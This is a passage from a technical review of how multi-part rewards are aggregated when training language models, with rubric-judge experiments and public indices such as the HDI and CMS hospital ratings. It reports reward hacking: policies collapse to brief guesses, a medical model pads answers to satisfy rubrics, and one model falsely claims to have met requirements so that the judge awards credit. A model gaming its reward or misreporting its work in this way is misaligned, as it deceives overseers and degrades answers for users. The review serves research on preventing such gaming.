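The formula lets a model gain reward by giving up accuracy for brevity. These runs used a bonus weight g of 1, so a long correct answer earned half as much as a short one. At that weight, a model gains by shortening its answer as long as it keeps more than half its chance of being right. With g = 0.25 it must keep more than four fifths, and with g = 4 more than one fifth. The 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% across that range of g, so the choice of g mattered less than this calculation suggests. The two Llama models lost more accuracy, falling from 76.6%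 to 65.7% and 62.7%.

Verma's gate opens gradually instead of requiring a fully correct answer:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the penalty and grounding terms include their weights. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma credits this rule with stopping the reward hacking, but the accompanying experiments are incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory, the run without the cost penalty was paused, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started.

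Under this gate, a wrong answer gets no grounding credit, but it also incurs no penalty for wasteful or malformed tool calls. The rule can fail to be monotone when the penalties are large. If they exceed the grounding credit by 1.5, a half-right answer scores 0.03 and a perfect one scores −0.10. Keeping the excess below about 1.08 prevents this.

### Choosing the component to gate on

To use a gate, someone must choose which component comes first. Li and colleagues automate the choice by training a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps, then measuring how far each copy has drifted from the original. They have each copy generate responses and, for each token, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the copy to its probability under the original model. The average of these logarithms is the drift per token, and the component with the smallest drift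 becomes the gate.

The method relies on shortcuts being responses the original model would almost never give. The 1.7B model drifted by 3.47 per token when trained on brevity alone, compared with 0.29 for correctness. Across both model sizes and all four planted components, drift was between 2.8 and 23 times as large for the planted component as for correctness, so the method chose correctness every time. Drift has to be measured on responses from the trained copy. When Li and colleagues used responses from the original model, the 4B model drifted less under brevity than under correctness, because the original model never produces the shortcut.

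The component with the smallest drift is not always the right one to put first. For example, if the model already meets a format requirement every time, every response in a group gets the same reward for it. Training on that requirement alone would leave the model unchanged, so the method would choose it as the gate. The gate would always be open, and the rule would become an ordinary sum of the other components. Developers who already know that correctness matters most can skip the extra runs.

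### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but recompute its weights, by default after every training step. Each component's priority is the product of three factors:

- Shortfall: softplus(5 × (average over all components − this component's average)), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ).
- Volatility: 1 + standard deviation / average.
- Progress: softplus(−5 × latest change in this component's average).

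The weights are proportional to the priorities and add up to the number of components. These are the settings for mathematics. The averages are running averages over recent batches.

Suppose accuracy, format and length are yes-or-no scores with steady averages of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. The weights are then about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others, so a quick wrong answer receives a reward of 0.13 instead of 2. In the earlier calculation, long working now gives the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 4% of the time. The reward stays monotone within the batch because the whole batch shares these weights.

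Qwen3-4B reached 45.9% accuracy with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each other component, and 60.7% with adaptive weights. Two rules from an earlier method, DRBO, also did worse. Giving more weight to low-scoring components reached 43.5%, and giving more weight to components that were improving quickly reached 51.2%.

Recomputing weights could make a policy cycle, especially with long gaps between updates. Yuan and colleagues tested gaps of one, two, four and eight steps, and final accuracy stayed between 58.3% and 60.7%, with no steady decline as the gaps grew. These final scores can't rule out swings during the run.

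The evidence for each of the three factors is weaker. Removing the progress factor lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points, yet this factor can hardly vary. The running average moves only a tenth of the way towards each new batch's score, so a batch that scores 0.2 above it changes the factor by about 7%. Much of the 3.6-point drop may be due to chance, because the main results come from single runs and one of the three problem sets has only 30 different problems. Each appears 32 times, but the model always picks its most likely next token, so the copies add little information. Across twelve settings of the method, accuracy ranged from 20.0% to 33.3% on that set, but only from 84.8% to 86.8% on the 500-problem set.

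The gap between adaptive and equal weights is too large to dismiss in this way. Accuracy on the 500-problem set was 86.6% with adaptive weights and 72.0% with equal weights. But the untrained model scored 86.4%, so on those problems adaptive weighting mainly kept training from lowering accuracy. It made little difference when the components improved together. When a reward model scored answers on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, Qwen3-4B averaged 79.5 with adaptive weights and 78.9 with equal weights.

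### How comparable the designs are

The table lists the main differences between the studies, including one by Ichihara and colleagues, who tested MO-GRPO mostly on translation.

| Study | Model sizes | What changed between runs | Remedy from the same team | Run on the main component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | Weights, and in some runs the algorithm | Adaptive weights | No |
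| Li and colleagues | 1.7 to 30 billion | Aggregation rule or normalisation | Gate | Yes |
| Ichihara and colleagues | 3 billion | Normalisation | MO-GRPO | For one translation model |
| Verma | 4 billion | Rule, and sometimes other settings | Smooth gate | Yes, but it stalled or collapsed |

Li and colleagues' design is the best for isolating the effect of the rule, because it holds the data, starting model and training budget fixed and includes a correctness-only run. One of the rules they borrowed from earlier work is equivalent to the equal-weight sum for yes-or-no scores, so its runs repeat the equal-weight runs and happen to show how much results vary by chance. For the Qwen models, the accuracies in each pair differ by less than one percentage point. This is better evidence of how much results vary among collapsed policies, which all end up guessing, than among policies that have not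 collapsed.

The experiment is not very realistic, because nobody would deliberately reward negative answers, and 200 tokens is a harsh target when the correctness-only models' responses average more than 300. Yuan and colleagues' format and length components are closer to ordinary practice, and Qwen3-4B still lost 18 points of accuracy with them.

All four teams tested their own remedies, so tests by other teams deserve extra weight. All the models are small by current standards, and the 30-billion-parameter one uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. The collapse came later in that model, but these experiments don't show whether much larger models would avoid it.

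### Where the studies disagree about normalisation

Ichihara and colleagues report that MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward component separately, prevents reward hacking. They trained models to translate from English using two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's Japanese readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its translation score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and some of its outputs were in English. In the Chinese task, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

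Much of this failure came from a faulty readability measure, which gave good scores to text in the wrong language. After Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for non-Chinese output, only 1.2% of ordinary GRPO's outputs were in another language. A judge model rated those outputs better than the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2% without the penalty. With the same penalty, the figure for MO-GRPO was 74.0%, so its advantage over ordinary GRPO nearly disappeared.

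MO-GRPO also did better on a simulated robot arm with four targets, averaging a total reward of 1.48 per step over five runs, compared with 1.29, though the results varied a lot between runs. When the two rewards were response quality and closeness to a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but it also means the model learned very little.

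Yuan and colleagues' results give some support to normalising each reward component separately. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B reached 52.5% accuracy under GDPO, which standardises each component, and 37.5% under GRPO. But the older algorithm PPO reached 54.3% without separate normalisation, and all three scores are below the untrained model's 55.9%.

Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO did not prevent collapse in any of their four settings, two in maths and two in programming, and that its scores were close to those of the plain sum. They did not test GDPO.

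Verma tried four versions of a per-component method that he calls GDPO, though he says it is not the published GDPO. None beat his gated reward, and he blames correlation between the components. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory after about 213 steps, so these runs are weak evidence about whether the idea works.

The first three studies probably conflict because their reward components are imbalanced in different ways. In the translation runs that Ichihara and colleagues plotted, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so ordinary GRPO optimised mainly for readability, and standardising reduced its influence. Li and colleagues' components are all yes-or-no scores on the same scale, but one is much easier to learn than the other. Standardising doesn't correct that and may make it worse at the start. Before training, 2.4% of the 1.7B model's responses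 were brief and 6.8% were correct. If every group had those rates, the gap between success and failure after standardising would be about 6.5 for brevity and 4.0 for correctness.

GDPO may have done better in Yuan and colleagues' runs because their reward components were compatible. A solution of up to 2,800 tokens can earn all three, whereas few correct solutions fit within 200 tokens. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, training with MO-GRPO always ends in guessing when responses rarely earn both components, but it can preserve correctness when responses earn both more often. Running GDPO and MO-GRPO on the same problems with a range of length targets would test this explanation.

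## Experiments with rubrics scored by a judge model

A program can check a maths answer, but not a reply to a worried parent. For tasks like this, developers write a rubric, and a second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn these judgements into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

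R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights, and *RAR^2* (2026) leaves these weights out of the denominator. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score, so there is no formula to examine.

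The explicit sum is monotone if avoiding a fault counts as a component, so any harm it causes must come from trading one criterion for another, from qualities the rubric leaves out, or from the judge's mistakes.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the explicit sum, using GRPO for 300 steps and three random seeds. It then tested the model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, with two sets of criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

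Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In an 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One criterion requires that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

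Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores. Its agreement with physicians' labels (balanced F1) was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. But the size of the fall depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the judge used in training, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training and 69.8 after. The share of physician criteria that Doubao-lite marked as met but DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5% to about 45%. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because the policy learned to satisfy one family of judges. But a judge from a third family, GPT-5.6-luna, also gave the trained model less than half the untrained model's score.

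### What the controls rule out

The table shows medical results for the 4B model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
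| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, one criterion on appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score (implicit) | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control alone doesn't rule out length as a cause of poor appropriateness. The grouped criteria are better evidence against length as the cause, because with them answers were longer than under the halved limit and still scored almost 8 points higher on appropriateness.

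With the summed reward, a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. Raising the weight of critical criteria did not help. Changing the weights also usually failed to prevent collapse in Li and colleagues' maths experiments.

The training data do not explain the fall either. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about equal to the best reinforcement learning result, making it the best method in the study on these two measures. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam at 4B and 12.0 points on a hard science test at 8B.

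The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. They do not count it as part of their method, because the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But the gain suggests that the original rubrics left out something important, and that how the criteria were added up was only part of the problem.

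### Regrouping the same criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the response meets all of its criteria. If group k has total weight Wₖ, the reward is

R = Σ Wₖ × (1 if every criterion in group k holds, otherwise 0) / Σ Wₖ

For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric puts them into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). When the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria, listing urgent warning signs earns 10/233 of the reward whatever else the answer contains. With groups, it earns nothing unless the answer also meets every other criterion in the same group.

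This changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a group has 25% of the weight and three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently. Raising the chance of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.020 to the expected reward if the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time. It adds only 0.002 if the model meets them 30% of the time. Under the sum, it adds 0.008 in both cases.

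Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the response presents only harmless explanations for the pain. This brought appropriateness to 36.8, still 17.3 points below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can gain by adding material that completes one group while it fails another.

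The all-or-nothing rule does not seem to be essential. A version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and implicit aggregation reached 36.7. None of these rewards gives points for a criterion by itself. Merging all criteria into one group reached 36.9, but in about two thirds of the response groups, every response then received the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from them.

ProRubric with a small KL penalty gives the best balance in the table. It kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5, while the sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 and 27.7.

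### Where judges preferred the trained model

The researchers ran the same comparison in three other domains, scoring appropriateness with four general criteria, including answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. They also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The last two columns give the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum.

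| Domain | Change in appropriateness, sum | Change, ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, training on the sum improved appropriateness, and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model even though its appropriateness fell. The judges disagreed about science, where the trained model's answers were more complete but much less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually rated the extra material as worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the sum on a research benchmark that rewards breadth (61.1 versus 62.9 at 4B).

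A model can also lose focus even when the rubric rewards it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and found that scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total rubric score rose. Its remedy sorts the criteria into broad dimensions, standardises each dimension within the group of responses and weights the dimensions equally. Over the last third of training, this raised the average score on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5, with almost the same total rubric reward. The gain was smaller in medicine (53.8 to 55.7), where the original weights were already more even. As with GDPO, standardising makes the order of two responses depend on the rest of the group.

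*Eat Your Precision* (2026) penalizes unneeded material directly. It treats coverage as recall, the share of the desired content that a response includes, and adds precision, the share of the response that is necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weights, a padded answer with recall of 0.8 and precision of 0.3 scores 0.44, while a tighter answer with recall of 0.6 and precision of 0.7 scores 0.65. The reward still rises whenever either component improves.

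### Testing a reward by editing answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also includes a test that requires no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in each reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
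| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

When the reward was a sum, naming an item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than rewording changed it. Even with ProRubric, deleting that advice lowered the reward by only 2.2 points.

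The same approach could test any composite reward for all three ways it can rise while a component falls. To test monotonicity, a developer would make one component worse, confirm that the other component scores have not changed, and see whether the composite rises. The developer can use algebra instead when the formula is known, but implicit aggregation has no formula, so edits are the practical test.

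A developer could test whether scores depend on the other responses in the group by placing an original answer and its edited version in several groups and computing their advantages in each. If the order of the two advantages changes between groups, the reward lacks independence of other options.

To find harmful trades, the developer would make two edits to the same answer, removing something difficult and adding something easy. If the effects in the table add up, deleting the key advice and naming an item would gain 6.4 points under the sum. The developer should also reword some answers, as the researchers did, to learn how large a score change could be noise.

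Such tests show which edits raise the reward, but not what a policy will learn. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the score by 18.9 points under the writing rubric and 10.8 under the science rubric, yet during training appropriateness rose in writing and fell in science. The tests also cover only the edits that someone thinks of, so they are worth repeating on answers from partly trained models.

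### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge can give a number instead of a yes or no. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the log probability the judge gives to "Yes" minus the log probability it gives to "No". They define a criterion's gain as its average score among responses that truly meet it minus its average among those that do not. A criterion's influence on the reward is proportional to its weight w times its gain Δ, so criteria with equal weights rarely have equal influence.

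In this example, response P meets criteria 2 and 3, and response Q meets only criterion 1.

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average | Average after clipping to ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −10 | 4 | 4 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Q | 10 | −4 | −4 | 0.67 | −1.33 |

The judge is right about every criterion, but Q has the higher average because the judge separates the two responses most sharply on criterion 1, where the gain is 20, compared with 8 for each of the other criteria.

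Fan and colleagues shifted and rescaled each criterion's scores so that they averaged 0 when the criterion was unmet and 1 when it was met. They did this with the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. This correction reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 84.89% to 79.14% with a stronger judge.

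To explain this, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain and the judge made no random errors. If the average gain is positive, B favours the response that meets more criteria. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the effect of the judge's deviations from its usual scores. For P and Q, B is 4, G is −5.33 and E is 0, so the total difference is −1.33 and Q scores higher.

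The correction removes G but enlarges some of the errors in E. Division by 20 reduces a 2-point error on criterion 1 to 0.1, but the same error on criterion 2 or 3 becomes 0.25. Unequal gains also don't always harm the ranking. A large gain on a criterion helps when only the better response meets it and hurts when only the worse one does. Mistral-7B's raw scores correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs with positive G and 86.4% of pairs with negative G.

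Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. Their rule works in four steps:

1. Pool the scores of every response in the group on every criterion.
2. Split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median.
3. Raise any score below the low median to that median, and lower any score above the high median to that one.
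4. Average each response's scores.

P and Q have medians of −4 and 4, and clipping puts P ahead. The rule raised the share of fully correct rankings from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B and from 84.89% to 85.37% with the stronger judge. It made a larger difference in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores, averaged over three seeds.

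However, the clipping limits depend on the group's scores, so adding another response can reverse the order of P and Q. If a third response scores −10, 10 and 10, the limits become −7 and 10. P's average is then 0.33 and Q's is 0.67, so Q is ahead again.

### Gates on essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria, but it is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce it to zero.

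The experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared this rubric reward with a reward for the final answer alone. The average score over 15 benchmarks was higher with the rubric reward for each training dataset (77.7 vs. 76.4, 78.1 vs. 76.4 and 78.2 vs. 77.4). But the rubric, the scoring method and the gate all changed together, so these results do not show how much the gate contributed.

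The gate's result also depends on the other responses in the group, because Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores across the group before applying the gate. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on two essential criteria, both above the pass threshold. If every response in the group scores 0.9 on both, all of them get full credit. If the others score 1.0, the rescaling lowers this response's two scores to 0.5, so both criteria count as only partly met and its reward is zero.

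*RUBAS* (2026) is a method for training agents to act safely. When an agent breaks a strict criterion, only the rubric dimension containing that criterion gets a penalty score, which replaces the score for the whole dimension. The method then takes a weighted average of all the dimension scores, so a good score on usefulness can still make up for some of a safety failure.

### Credit that follows dependencies

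Some criteria matter only if another one holds. Citing evidence well is worth little if the facts are wrong, and omitting a medical caveat matters only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw these dependencies as a graph. If criterion i has a judge's score pᵢ and depends on one other criterion, whose adjusted score is q, its own adjusted score is

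qᵢ = pᵢ × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

λ is the share of credit that survives when the other criterion fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If a response scores 0.3 on facts and 0.9 on use of evidence, a strong prerequisite lowers the evidence score to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A hard gate would lower it to zero. With several prerequisites, the rule multiplies the corresponding factors.

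The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks over three training runs.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Softened credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates used the same graph as the softened rule but did worse than the flat sum, which ignores the graph. The graph has to be right, since one with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, compared with 56.7 for the flat sum and 62.9 for the real graph. Writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and using the flat sum achieved about half of the gain. In a blind comparison, people preferred the softened rule's answers to the flat sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties.

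Softened credit can break monotonicity when a fault has a negative weight. Suppose giving medical advice has a weight of 2, omitting a caveat has a weight of −5, and the judge scores the omission at 0.9. A response with no advice gets 0, because the penalty does not apply. Adding advice without the caveat lowers the total to 2 − (5 × 0.9) = −2.5. A developer may want this, since advice without a caveat can be worse than none, but it also gives the policy an incentive to avoid giving advice at all.

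### Gates and sums when the judge makes mistakes

A gate amplifies the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge is wrong about each criterion 5% of the time, independently, a response that meets eight criteria passes a gate that requires all eight only 66% of the time. Under a sum, it earns 95% of the points on average. But a gate also creates a larger gap between the expected rewards of a complete response and one with a single failure. The table compares two such responses, dividing the expected gap between their rewards by the standard deviation of that gap. Higher numbers mean that the better response gets the higher reward more reliably.

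| Criteria | Error rate | Sum | Gate on all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The gate does better when the judge is accurate, and the sum does better when there are many criteria and the judge is often wrong. The sum can also distinguish a response that fails two criteria from one that fails five, an advantage not shown in the table.

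Multiplying judge errors may explain why all-or-nothing groups helped in the ProRubric experiments while Lv and colleagues' hard gates did harm. ProRubric's judge reads a whole group and gives one verdict, so separate errors do not multiply. Lv and colleagues combined separate verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge. Even when a criterion and its prerequisite had both passed, their hard gates kept 19% of the criterion's credit on average, and the softened rule kept 27%. In cases that people had labelled, the hard gates kept 23% and the softened rule kept 65%.

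Yu and colleagues' setting suits a gate better. Their rubrics average about three criteria, and a program checks roughly 60% of these. For those, the judge extracts the response's stated value without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. The trained judge assessed 95% of criteria correctly on ordinary responses, but it wrongly gave credit for 18% of criteria on responses designed to fool it, or 21% without the program.

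Judging the same response repeatedly can help a developer decide which criteria are reliable enough for a gate. *RAR^2* separates stable differences between responses from the noise in judging a single response. A criterion is a poor choice for a gate if its verdict changes when the same response is judged again, but a consistent verdict can also be wrong.

Neither a sum nor a gate protects against a policy that learns to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on science rubrics increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without providing the content. By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. When the same judge regraded those responses after being told not to give credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A sum would give undeserved points for each false claim the judge accepts,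 and a gate would open if the judge accepted all the claims it depends on.

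## Composite scores in use: public indices and released AI models

Governments and AI companies also use composite scores outside experiments. Such a score can mislead because its formula is flawed, a component measures the wrong thing, or the data are false. Only flaws in the formula are direct evidence about aggregation rules.

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank ended the index in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data. In the 2018 edition, China ranked 78th but would have ranked 85th with correct data, an error that a different formula could not have fixed.

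### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into the Human Development Index (HDI). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the formula:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Each component runs from 0 to 1 between two fixed limits, called goalposts. Health is (life expectancy − 20)/65, and income is log(income/100)/log(750), with income in dollars adjusted for local prices. Education is the plain average of two measures of schooling.

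Until 2010, the Human Development Index (HDI) was the arithmetic mean of its three components. The UN Development Programme switched to the geometric mean so that the components would no longer be perfect substitutes. Both versions are strictly monotone between the minimum and maximum values set for the index's indicators, so the dispute over the change is about how much of one component should make up for a loss in another.

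In 2023 Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. If life expectancy fell by one year, income would have to rise by about $364, or 9.6%, to keep the HDI the same. Under a plain average with the same goalposts, the required rise would be $408, or 10.7%, and that percentage would be the same for every country because income enters as a logarithm. The HDI uses a geometric mean, so the percentage depends on how far life expectancy and income are above their lower goalposts. It is 11.1% for a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, but 0.3%, or 36 cents, for a country with an income of $110 and a life expectancy of 50.

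Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found that under the 2010 HDI a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. That is a ratio of over 17,000, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose healthcare system collapsed could still see its HDI rise with a little economic growth.

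These exchange rates come from the aggregation rule and the choice of goalposts. A geometric mean responds to percentage changes, and when income is barely above its lower goalpost, a few more cents can raise the income component by a large percentage. A product of rewards also responds to percentage changes. Raising correctness from 0.01 to 0.02 offsets halving the brevity score, whatever that score was. But Ravallion bases his warning on the formula, and he does not report that any government neglected health to raise its HDI.

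The index also values schooling at many times its economic return, according to Ravallion (2012) in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. Benin's score would stay the same if average schooling among adults rose by one year and income fell from $3,806 to about $2,870.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls Ravallion's criticism compelling. However, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's proposed replacement has more sensible exchange rates than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings.

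One advantage of the geometric mean is that moving the upper goalpost for health doesn't change the ranking, as it can with a plain average, because the move multiplies every country's health component by the same factor. The same is true of income, except for countries above the $75,000 limit, where extra income adds nothing. UNDP (2014) has since held the upper goalposts constant anyway, which also makes scores easier to compare between years.

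### A hospital that improved and lost two stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, began giving hospitals one to five stars in 2016. Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, explains how the formula worked. CMS divided the measures of quality into seven groups, such as mortality and safety, and fixed the weight of each group. Within a group, a statistical model set the weights. It assumed that each hospital had one hidden level of quality, f, behind all the measures in the group:

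measure i = νᵢ + δᵢ × f + random error

Here νᵢ is a constant, and δᵢ reflects how strongly measure i is associated with the hidden factor. Measures more strongly associated with the factor got more weight.

The measures in each group were only weakly correlated. The main factor typically explained only 20–40% of the variance, while analysts usually look for at least 70–90%. When correlations are this weak, the model can put nearly all the weight on one measure, and a tiny change in the national data can shift the weight to another. In the safety group, a complications measure called PSI-90 counted for up to 90% of the score, according to Healthcare Economist's *A critique of hospital star ratings* (2021).

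In the ratings due in July 2018, most of that weight moved to complications from hip and knee surgery, which affect far fewer patients. Rush University Medical Center dropped from five stars to three, even though it had improved on many measures. CMS withheld the ratings after complaints, but did not significantly change the method for the next release. It later weighted the measures equally.

A CMS official blamed the changed 2018 ratings on an update to how PSI-90 was calculated. The update may well have triggered the shift, but under the aggregation rule, it also changed the weights of the other measures. Adelman shows that a hospital could get a lower score even if it improved on every measure relative to all other hospitals. The poverty-index study found the same kind of failure in simulations, while the CMS failure affected ratings that were about to be published.

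A single hospital has little control over national correlations, so the Rush case is not evidence of gaming. Adelman objects that administrators could not predict the weights and so did not know what to improve. His alternative gives each hospital its own weights, chosen within limits to bring its score as close as possible to those of the best performers. Under conditions he sets out, a hospital that improves relative to all the others then gets a higher score.

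### A bonus for even scores

CMS also rates private Medicare health plans, using a rule that can directly penalise an improvement. Plans with four or more stars earn bonus payments, as Becker's *CMS posts 2026 Medicare Advantage star ratings* explains. According to CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025), each plan gets one to five stars on each measure. CMS takes the weighted mean of these stars and adds a reward factor that depends on the mean and the variance:

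| Mean, compared with other plans | Low variance | Medium variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85th percentile or above | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 65th to 85th percentile | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Below the 65th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hypothetical plan is rated on 40 equally weighted measures. It has five stars on ten measures, four stars on sixteen, three stars on eight, two stars on four and one star on two. For the overall rating, the 65th percentile of the mean is 3.65, and variance counts as high from 1.263. The table shows the effect of raising one measure by one star, leaving out a small separate adjustment for members' income and disability.

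| Change | Mean | Variance | Reward factor | Total | Rounded to half a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.700 | 1.241 | 0.1 | 3.800 | 4 |
| A four becomes a five | 3.725 | 1.281 | 0 | 3.725 | 3.5 |
| A one becomes a two | 3.725 | 1.128 | 0.1 | 3.825 | 4 |

When this plan improves a measure on which it already does well, it loses half a star and its bonus payment. The loss comes from the aggregation rule, which works like the variance penalty and the Mazziotta-Pareto indices but changes in steps. The thresholds depend on other plans' results, so a plan's reward factor can change even when its own measures do not.

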